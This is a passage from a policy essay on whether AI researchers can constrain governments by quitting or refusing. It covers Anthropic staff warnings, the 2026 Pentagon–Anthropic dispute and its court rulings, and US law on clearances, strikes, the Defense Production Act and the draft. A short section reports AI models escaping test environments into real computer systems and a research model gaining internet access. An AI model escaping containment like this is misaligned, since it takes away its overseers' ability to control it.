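Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

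Hubinger gave Coxon's warning an authority that someone four months into the job could not. But he spoke as an employee and did not say he would stop working. The argument over quitting and refusing already includes a respectable case for staying. From the leaders' point of view, though, people who keep doing work they think might kill everyone are not threatening to withhold anything.

The public response was large. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about a million for a similar warning by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty.

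Lichtenberg doubts that the argument made the difference, since Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, had given much the same warning after leaving Google in 2023. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, so politicians had an audience for bad news about AI. Lichtenberg also suggests that attention attracts more attention, and that a post can take off for fairly arbitrary reasons. The Göttingen physicists owed much of their publicity in 1957 to similar luck. Researchers who resign publicly have little control over whether people are ready to listen.

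Much less changed at the companies. Anthropic had lost one recent recruit, and Axios described the companies as going full speed ahead even while they all but begged for regulation or a global pause.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, twelve days after Coxon's resignation, and resumed on October 1. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's own account, published in November, attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. No public evidence connects the pause with any resignation.

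Similar incidents had led to pauses before Coxon spoke out. Huamani reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some evaluations during the summer after their models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems. A model's escape was reason enough to stop in September, though staff worries may have made executives quicker to do so.

The pause is also a weak test of the argument about staff incentives. Few researchers would change employers over eleven days without a training run, but a safety board might want to stop a run for months.

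## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's executives, with support from their staff, refused to give in to government pressure. In the Google and OpenAI cases, staff were trying to persuade their own executives. Anthropic's refusal is the nearest test so far of what happens when a state presses the builders of advanced AI and they say no. It is an imperfect comparison for a government AGI project because the Pentagon was Anthropic's customer and did not run the company.

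### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military customers allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine decides to kill without a person's approval. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions. Most of the details come from the undisputed facts listed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

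Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also worried that the law had not kept up with AI surveillance. The government can legally buy location records and other personal data from brokers, and a model could turn them into a profile of every citizen. In a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, Amodei told staff that late in the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept the existing terms if Anthropic deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", which covered the case he feared most.

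Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, the two limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon in practice. Officials objected to a supplier forbidding anything lawful at all. They seem to have resisted conceding mainly because they expected further demands to follow. Leaders of a state AGI project might refuse a four-month pause for the same reason, even if the pause would do the project little harm.

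On February 24 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had other vendors and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27. After that he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because they implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and that Claude was essential to it. A defence official had already told Axios that "we need them and we need them now", as quoted by longform.social.

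Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws.

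Anthropic won in California. On March 26, Judge Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from someone else. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had misapplied a law aimed at saboteurs. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The government's own conduct had also weakened its case. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon official Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". In April senior officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

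The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the second designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order, in which the judges describe Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. They weighed a contained financial loss for one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that an unpredictable model from a vendor the government distrusts could count as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 a divided panel upheld the exclusion, as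 ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because, in three major cases since 2018, it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

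If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude an American company that has done nothing more hostile than reject its terms and explain why. Other companies whose staff want them to refuse the Pentagon's terms will then know that they risk exclusion.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter urging their own leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands. They wrote that the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies for the terms Anthropic had rejected, and was trying to divide them "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026).

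This described the companies' position well. A company that refuses alone is punished and loses the contract to a rival. If they all refuse, the Pentagon has nobody else to buy from and can hardly blacklist every frontier AI company. So each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, much as each engineer's does in the threshold model. Staff at two rivals were trying to change those expectations by signing the same letter.

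Fortune (2026) reported that more than 330 people had signed the letter by February 27. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* later counted 691 signers from Google and 96 from OpenAI, all current staff. Lovely puts the final totals at nearly 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI. OpenAI had several thousand employees by then, so only a few percent signed. Unlike the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, this one didn't threaten a walkout.

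It also came late, after OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for some of their Pentagon work. On the day of the deadline, Altman said in a television interview that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and he questioned the Pentagon's threats. That night, hours after the government cut Anthropic off, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified use.

OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the agreement also let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and it relied on existing law, technical safeguards and OpenAI's security-cleared engineers to enforce the limits. Amodei told his staff that this was "safety theater". He had an interest in criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, but people inside OpenAI were unhappy too. OpenAI kept the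 contract, but within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added a more explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

Some OpenAI staff went further and took Anthropic's side in court. They and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity with the D.C. Circuit in March, and filed again in April. In the California case, 38 people from AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage specialists from openly debating AI's dangers.

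Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned on March 7. She accepted that AI has a role in national security but thought that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal weapons without human authorization, deserved more deliberation than OpenAI gave them. Her departure embarrassed the company but could not delay the contract, because the Pentagon was buying language models and OpenAI had already revised the wording before she left. Her position was close to that of René Mayrhofer, the phone security specialist who left Google that spring.

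### Did anyone count the people who might leave?

There is very little sign that officials feared Anthropic's researchers would quit rather than work under compulsion, although such a fear would be the best available evidence that governments take staff leverage seriously. Fortune (2026) reported speculation by outside commentators that some staff would resign if Amodei gave in. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that his stance had won support from employees and might help him recruit idealistic engineers. Anthropic's position was that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose, which suggests that its staff would have objected. But no public document shows Amodei or any official estimating how many people would leave.

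The four-page memo in which Michael justified the label covers Anthropic's behaviour in the press and possible tampering with Claude. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that he had thought about losing the company, which is different from compelling it and then losing its researchers. Officials may have discussed the second possibility without writing it down. They never carried out their threat to use the Defense Production Act, so they never learned whether researchers would leave if the company were compelled.

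The effect of a walkout would have depended on what the government ordered. Supplying an existing model takes few people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude does not change once it is running on the military's systems, and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. If every researcher at the company had resigned on February 27, the Pentagon could probably have kept using the version of Claude it already had. Similarly, staff who resign from a state AGI project can delay the next model, but they cannot take away the one its leaders already have.

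Changing a model is much harder to compel. *Understanding AI* raised the possibility that Claude might decline tasks that break Anthropic's rules, so access alone would not satisfy the Pentagon. Officials talked of forcing the company to adapt the model. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that whether the Act allows this is disputed and depends on exactly what the government demands. Even if it does, someone who understands the training has to do the work.

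jhallard, who used to work at a frontier laboratory, imagines how that would go. Anthropic delivers the altered model, but it takes twice as long as usual, because people stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Then three or four senior people leave within a month, probably beginning with the alignment researchers whose work the order affected most. Their colleagues have to take over systems they only half understand, and research slows down across the company. The scenario is invented, and it relies on conditions that a state monopoly would remove. Its researchers are rich, and they can move to a rival laboratory whenever they like.

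### A refusal with a company behind it

Anthropic kept refusing, and the Pentagon got what it wanted from other companies. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was about to finish moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models. That was about seven months after the label, and it is a rare measurement of how long a government takes to replace a frontier supplier. It probably underestimates the delay a refusal could cause in a government AGI project, because several rivals wanted the business and Claude kept running during the changeover, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with.

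The refusal was expensive, but a company could bear it. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers wrote to ask what the label meant for them. But Anthropic had the money to fight, lawyers who could get an injunction within weeks, and a chief executive whom newspapers would quote.

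Amodei's refusal also solved a collective-action problem for Anthropic's employees. Because he could refuse on behalf of the whole company, engineers who agreed with him could keep working as usual, and nobody had to go first or guess how many colleagues would follow. At Google, where the leadership said yes, about a thousand signatures achieved very little.

In a single state project, staff would have no company to refuse on their behalf and no rival laboratory to join if they lost their jobs. They would also have less protection for speaking out. Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because she saw the measures as the state using its sovereign power against a private critic. She explained that courts let the government restrict its own employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional if applied to the public.

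Rival companies also helped the Pentagon, however, which could do without Anthropic because OpenAI was willing to step in the same night. A monopoly project would have no such substitute, so a refusal that its staff did manage to organize would do far more damage. The dispute offers only a hint of how leaders would react. Claude was reportedly the only AI system in use for the military's most sensitive classified work when Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, yet he settled on excluding the company before a replacement was in place. But he had said that he had many other vendors to choose from, and leaders of a monopoly project would have none.

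### Should engineers have a say?

Many people who dislike mass surveillance still think Anthropic was wrong. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department.

Despite the insults, there is a serious argument against refusal. Voters can remove a president but not an engineer. Engineers have leverage because their skills are scarce, but that gives them no better claim to decide a question of war than a nurse or a bus driver has. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits is making law for everyone without having been elected. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work.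 Anyone who defends refusal must also defend it for people with different politics. The engineers who block a reckless training run this year might block a treaty inspection or a safety pause next year, and OpenAI's staff have already used their leverage to defeat a safety board.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) presents the objection for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not supply a system the military depends on and also keep control over how the military lawfully uses it.

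That narrows the disagreement a lot, because Anthropic mostly claimed the right that Thayer grants. It offered to leave, and its limits were promises in a contract that it had no technical means to enforce and could not see the Pentagon breaking. A supplier that refuses to take part in a military activity does not stop the military from carrying it out. The best evidence for the other side is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, at which he says Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for exceptions. That arrangement would have come close to a veto over operations, though the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought anything beyond its usage policy.

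On a state AGI project, there would be less difference between declining to take part and blocking the work. The Pentagon could buy from eight companies, so one company's refusal left the decision with the government. But if only three people can start a training run and all three decline, they have stopped it, even if they didn't intend to. The staff whose refusal would be the strongest remaining check are therefore also the most open to the democratic objection that unelected people shouldn't overrule the government.

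Refusing an order is easier to defend as democratic if the order is illegal. Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders, and few people think this makes an army undemocratic. If Congress has given a safety board binding power to forbid a run, and a president orders the run anyway, engineers who refuse are upholding a decision by elected legislators. This argument is weaker if Congress has repealed the board's powers, or if the president claims an emergency authority that no court has yet ruled on. It also would not have helped Amodei much, because the data purchases he feared were legal.

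Conscience can justify refusal in more cases, but it justifies less in each. Many democracies excuse conscientious objectors even from conscription, on the principle that a majority may decide to fight without forcing every individual to take part. An engineer can rely on that principle to resign or refuse a task. The principle is harder to apply to organizing 170 colleagues to leave together, because the aim is then to change the policy. Unions regularly do this, and strikes are legitimate in most democracies, but a strike is an exercise of power, and strikers have to defend its aim.

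What the staff demand matters here as much as it did in the bargaining model. Staff who insist that leaders obey an existing veto are asking for less power for themselves than staff who want to choose when the country builds AGI. Those defending the veto also have a stronger case if the override is secret, because voters cannot hold a president to account for an override they have never heard of. The objection would be strongest against engineers who tried to stop a project only because they disagreed with it, after Congress had debated it in public and approved it with the safety board's consent.

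## What the law lets a state do to people who want to leave or refuse

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and then sue. But an engineer on a state AGI project would work for the government, and would probably need its permission to enter the building. American law gives officials a lot of power over access and secrets, but much less power to make a person keep working.

### Getting and losing a clearance

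Applicants for a security clearance list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use on a form, and investigators check the answers. Officials then apply thirteen guidelines and resolve any doubt against the applicant. No guideline disqualifies a person for opposing a policy. But the government chooses whom to sponsor for a clearance, so it can, without giving a reason, leave out a researcher who has signed open letters about pausing AI.

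Taking away a clearance is quicker, because an agency can suspend access the same day and provide the written reasons and an appeal later. The employee may still be on the payroll but can no longer do the job.

The most famous case is that of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whose clearance the Atomic Energy Commission suspended in December 1953. Most of the charges concerned old Communist associations, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing that lasted about four weeks, a three-member board found him loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954, a day before the clearance was due to expire, the commission upheld the result 4–1. It relied on his character and associations and dropped the hydrogen bomb as a reason.

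By then Oppenheimer was a consultant whom the commission rarely consulted, so it did not need his labour. Its decision ended his influence. The case is therefore good evidence of how a government can silence an adviser, but not of how it would treat someone whose departure would stop the work. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested, but the laboratory kept making weapons. The energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, citing a flawed process.

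The Supreme Court made security clearance decisions very hard to challenge in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job when the Navy denied him a clearance over criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. The justices held 5–3 that the board hearing his appeal could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. They reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might give away secrets is a job for the executive.

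People who lose a clearance still have a small chance in court if they argue that the revocation violated the Constitution. In March 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. That December a federal judge ordered the government to restore it, finding that the revocation was probably retaliation. An engineer who lost a clearance for refusing to start a forbidden training run might win on similar grounds, but if the ruling took nine months, as it did for Zaid, the run could already be over.

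Being valuable to the government only partly protects a scientist. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, revoked 37 security clearances at once, including that of Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist who worked on AI at the National Security Agency (NSA). Like the Army officers who drafted Rossi Lomanitz in 1943, Gabbard was willing to lose a specialist whose employer wanted to keep him.

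### Why cleared staff are slow to replace

Clearances also give the staff some leverage, because a replacement needs one too. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, examines how quickly the US government could bring in outside AI specialists during a crisis. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year. If a project hires first and vets afterwards, a replacement may wait nine to eighteen months before seeing any code. Doing both at once would still take at least six months.

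If vetting replacements alone stretches the delay from a walkout to nine months, leaders should agree to a four-month pause once they put the chance of a walkout above 4/9, or about 44%. In the earlier example, where substitutes were quick to find, the threshold was 80%.

The pool of substitutes is small as well. Only citizens can get full clearances, and the think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. LawAI adds that drug-use rules may put off candidates from Silicon Valley, and that conflict-of-interest rules are awkward for people who own shares in AI companies. One of the schemes for borrowing outside experts excludes for-profit companies, where many of the experts work.

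But leaders can relax most of these rules. They can grant interim access, as Groves in effect did when he cleared scientists he distrusted but needed. A project formed by taking over a company would start with that company's staff and would only have to vet them. LawAI also recommends a reserve corps of experts who already hold clearances, plus contractors on retainer who could start at once. Both are sensible preparations for an AI emergency, but they would also help leaders quickly replace scientists who walked out.

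### Silence after leaving

Everyone who gets a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases them. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also promise to submit relevant writing for review before they publish it.

Frank Snepp, a CIA officer who had served in Saigon, broke that promise in 1977 with a book about the chaotic American evacuation. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still let the government take everything he earned from the book, because he had skipped the review. The justices ruled 6–3 without hearing oral argument.

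Someone who publishes secrets can go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, and judges have not allowed defendants to argue that publication served the public. A departing engineer could therefore say "I resigned because I think AGI is dangerous", but perhaps not "I resigned because the president overrode the safety board", if officials had classified the override. Joseph Rotblat was ordered to keep silent in a similar way when he left Los Alamos, whereas no law stopped Jacob Coxon from explaining why he left Anthropic.

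A 1998 law gives employees and contractors of intelligence agencies a lawful way to tell Congress about an "urgent concern." They can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. These deadlines add up to three weeks, so Congress might well hear of the concern before a training run that takes months is finished.

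Congress excluded differences of opinion about public policy from the definition of an "urgent concern." An engineer's report that leaders broke the statute creating the safety board qualifies, but a report that a lawful training run is reckless may count only as an opinion. The law also covers only intelligence activities. An AGI project in the Energy Department might not be one, so its staff might have to use that department's own inspector general.

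Agency heads can also obstruct the process. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible. The inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed. The committees received it within weeks, because the inspector general persisted and Congress was ready to fight for it.

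### The NSA and the cryptography teams

Private AI companies began to face rules of this kind in late 2026. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and confine any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private talks back to the summer and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Reuters' sources, however, said that Google had paused as well, according to the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

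The NSA is also considering a requirement that people in the AI industry hold clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and another that would give it the first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish how the agency would enforce the requirements or whether they would be formal rules. The government has rarely required clearances of people doing theoretical science with their own ideas, though it often requires them of contractors who handle its secrets.

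The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, even if the government paid for none of the work. In 1978 the NSA obtained such an order against George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. His university protested, and the government withdrew the order within two months.

In 2026 the NSA wanted the companies to slow down, so it was not trying to override a veto. But leaders who did want to override one could use the same arrangement, in which a small cleared team knows about the work and their colleagues do not. Most foreign researchers would have to drop out. Each remaining member would be harder to replace, and ten people can reach an agreement more easily than 200. But a security agency would have approved all ten, and they could not count on their managers for support. Sam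 Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to claim the decision about who sees what in this field.

### Quitting, refusing and striking

A civilian federal employee can resign at any time, and the regulations let the employee choose the date and have the reasons entered in the official record.

Refusal also has some protection. Agencies may not punish most federal employees for declining an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. If Congress had given the safety board its veto by statute, this protection would cover an engineer who declined to start a run the board had forbidden. Congress exempted the intelligence agencies, however, and *Egan* weakens the protection elsewhere. A manager who cannot fire the engineer for refusing might persuade the security office to revoke the engineer's clearance, and the board that protects federal employees cannot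 review whether the revocation was justified.

Acting together is much riskier, because striking against the federal government is a crime that carries up to a year and a day in prison. In August 1981 nearly 13,000 air traffic controllers struck anyway. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then fired more than 11,000. Their union had counted on their being hard to replace, since a controller takes years to train. The government kept planes flying by cutting the number of flights and using supervisors, controllers who had stayed and others borrowed from the military. Rebuilding the workforce took years, but Reagan evidently preferred that to the demands he expected from other unions if he gave in. The leaders of an AGI project could not borrow substitutes from the military, but they too might fire strikers and accept the loss.

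Resigning together might not avoid the ban on strikes. New Jersey's highest court held in 1968 that teachers who quit en masse during a dispute had in effect gone on strike. Federal prosecutors might say the same about a conditional pledge to resign, which would be the best way for staff to coordinate but also looks the most like a strike.

Employees of a private contractor generally may strike. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a president can ask a court to suspend a strike for up to 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. President Truman first used this power in 1948, against unions at the nuclear laboratory in Oak Ridge. But the same law bars courts from ordering an individual to work without consent, so any individual could still leave. Eighty days would also be too short to finish most of the work that a walkout interrupted.

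### The Defense Production Act stops short of people

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the expiry date as September 30, 2026. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved it to December 11, and President Trump signed the stopgap law containing that division on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October, the administration was still using DPA money for a gas pipeline and power lines, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Act was therefore still in force in early December, but was due to expire within days unless Congress renewed it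 again.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise "contracts or orders (other than contracts of employment)" needed for national defence. The president can therefore order a company to put a government training run ahead of other customers' work, but cannot use this power to order an engineer to stay and carry it out. If its key researchers had all resigned, the company could truthfully say it was unable to fill the order.

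A government lawyer might argue that an engineer's work is a service the president can allocate, because a neighbouring clause lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" and does not repeat the exclusion for employment contracts. But it would be odd for Congress to protect employment contracts in one clause and remove that protection in the next, and a court would read both clauses with the constitutional ban on forced labour in mind.

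The fifth title of the original Act gave the president power to settle labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but Congress let that title expire. The Act also bars the president from using it to control wages without Congress's approval, so a state project could not use it to hold down the salaries that rivals offer its staff. Congress could change any of this at the next renewal. It has renewed the Act at least 53 times, and in April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 to advance a bill to modernize it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

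### Forced labour and the draft

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, also forbids "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court has read it to protect a worker's freedom to quit. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), it struck down a Florida law under which a labourer who took an advance and then stopped working could go to jail for fraud. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the ordinary defence against bad pay or treatment is the right to change employers, and that employers have little reason to improve conditions if workers cannot leave. Hirschman made a similar point about exit and voice 26 years later.

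Judges also refuse to order people to perform personal services they have contracted to provide. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English court stopped the opera singer Johanna Wagner from appearing at a rival theatre, but it would not make her sing for the one she had signed with.

The Thirteenth Amendment has an exception for duties that citizens owe the state. Florida once required able-bodied men to spend six days a year working on the roads, unless they sent a substitute or paid three dollars. Jake Butler did none of these and received 30 days in jail. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the Supreme Court upheld his sentence, reasoning that the amendment was never meant to abolish traditional duties such as service in the army, in the militia or on juries. Two years later, in the *Selective Draft Law Cases*, it unanimously upheld the military draft.

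Congress could therefore lawfully draft AI researchers into the armed forces. Its power to draft them into a civilian laboratory is less certain. The road-work case is a weak precedent for requiring two years of work in a data centre, because it involved only six days of labour, which people could avoid by paying three dollars. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt asked for a law that would let the government direct civilians to essential jobs. The House passed a version in 1945, but the Senate rejected the final bill, so the courts never had to decide whether such a law was constitutional.

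Truman came closest to using the draft against people who refused to work. On May 25, 1946, during a national rail strike, he asked Congress for power to draft strikers into the Army. The unions settled while he was still speaking. The House approved the request that day by 306 to 13, but the Senate refused. The threat may have helped bring about the settlement, although one was already close. It was also aimed at people whose work is easy to check, since anyone can see whether trains are running.

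The government has had no general power to draft anyone since 1973. Men still have to register between 18 and 25, but many senior researchers are older and some are women, so a draft aimed at them would need a new law. That law could be modeled on a standby plan that Selective Service, the agency that would run a draft, has kept since the late 1980s for calling up male and female health workers, including doctors and nurses, up to their mid-forties. In 2003 Selective Service officials suggested a similar scheme for other scarce skills, including computing, but the Pentagon did not pursue it.

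During the Korean War, the Army drafted Stanley Orloff, a psychiatrist, under a special law for doctors. He would not say whether he had ever been a Communist, so the Army refused to make him an officer and put him to work as a laboratory technician. By the time his case reached the Supreme Court, the government had conceded that it should use him as a doctor. The justices declined to release him or supervise his duties, noting in *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953) that "judges are not given the task of running the Army". The Army could keep a specialist it did not trust, but it went months without using him as a doctor.

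### Technologists in uniform

A researcher who accepts a military commission gives the government powers it would otherwise need a new law to obtain. In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives, and swore in four lieutenant colonels: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. The Army expected each to serve about 120 hours a year as an adviser.

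Most of the time a reservist is legally a civilian. But after declaring a national emergency, a president can order reservists to active duty for up to 24 months, longer than the 18-month delay in the bargaining example. On active duty, wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful order is a crime. A resignation takes effect only when the service accepts it, and an officer who submits one and leaves for good before hearing that it has been accepted is guilty of desertion under the military code.

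An officer may disobey an unlawful order, but at some personal risk, because courts-martial presume that orders are lawful. A military judge would decide afterwards whether the president could override the safety board, and few engineers would want to risk years in prison on that ruling.

Detachment 201 matters mainly as a precedent. If a state AGI project offered commissions to its key engineers, perhaps as an honour or as a quick way around civilian hiring rules, those who accepted would give up their right to leave, possibly years before they had any reason to. Nobody has suggested that the Army commissioned the unit's four members, who were senior executives and advisers, to stop them from leaving.

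### Foreign researchers and borders

The government also has leverage over foreign researchers through their visas. A researcher on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could ignore this deadline because other companies were offering to sponsor them. If a single state project had absorbed the frontier companies, researchers who quit might have no other employer to sponsor them.

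However, the government would have trouble using visa pressure inside a secret project, because most of the people it could threaten with deportation could not get security clearances. The pressure would work better under soft nationalization, where foreign researchers still work at private companies.

A state can also try to keep people in the country. The United States did this to Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties and decided to return to China. Immigration officials ordered his deportation as a subversive but also barred him from leaving, because he knew too much about rockets. They confined him to the Los Angeles area for about five years. During that time he taught at Caltech and wrote a textbook on control theory, but he did no rocket work for the Army. The government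 let him leave in 1955, during talks about American prisoners in China, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

American officials can still stop a foreigner from leaving if they believe the person would reveal defence secrets. They can also revoke a citizen's passport on national security grounds, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), but neither power lets them force anyone to work.

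China's rules are stricter. Its law on civil servants forbids people to resign if their posts involve state secrets or their important work is unfinished. Staff who leave secret work must wait out a cooling-off period before they can move freely, and ministries can bar any citizen from going abroad if they think the trip might harm national security or interests. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some staff at the AI company DeepSeek had handed in their passports. DeepSeek is private, so its researchers could presumably still change jobs within China.

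Employers' claims about who is irreplaceable depend a good deal on their audience. In 2018 a state rocket institute in Xi'an tried to get back Zhang Xiaoping, an engine designer who had left for a private company. It told a labour tribunal that losing him could affect the country's plans to send people to the Moon. When its statement leaked and the public asked why he had been paid so little, the institute said he was not that important.

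### Holding people and getting work from them

These tools differ in whom they reach and in what they can physically prevent:

| Tool | Can it stop someone leaving the job? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a clearance | No, it forces the person out | The project loses the person too |
| Secrecy duties | No | They silence the person after departure |
| Ban on federal strikes | No, but it can punish leaving together | One person can still resign |
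| Defense Production Act | No | It binds companies and excludes employment contracts |
| Visa pressure | No | Few foreigners could work on a secret project |
| Exit ban | No, only the country | The person can stay at home |
| Draft | Yes | Congress would have to pass a new law |
| Reserve commission called to active duty | Yes | The person must have accepted the commission |
| Chinese ban on resigning from secret posts | Yes | It covers civil servants, and most AI researchers work for companies |

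Most of the American legal tools only penalize scientists for leaving. That can be enough to stop a whole walkout without detaining anyone, because if a penalty deters the people who would leave first, those who would have followed them may stay too.

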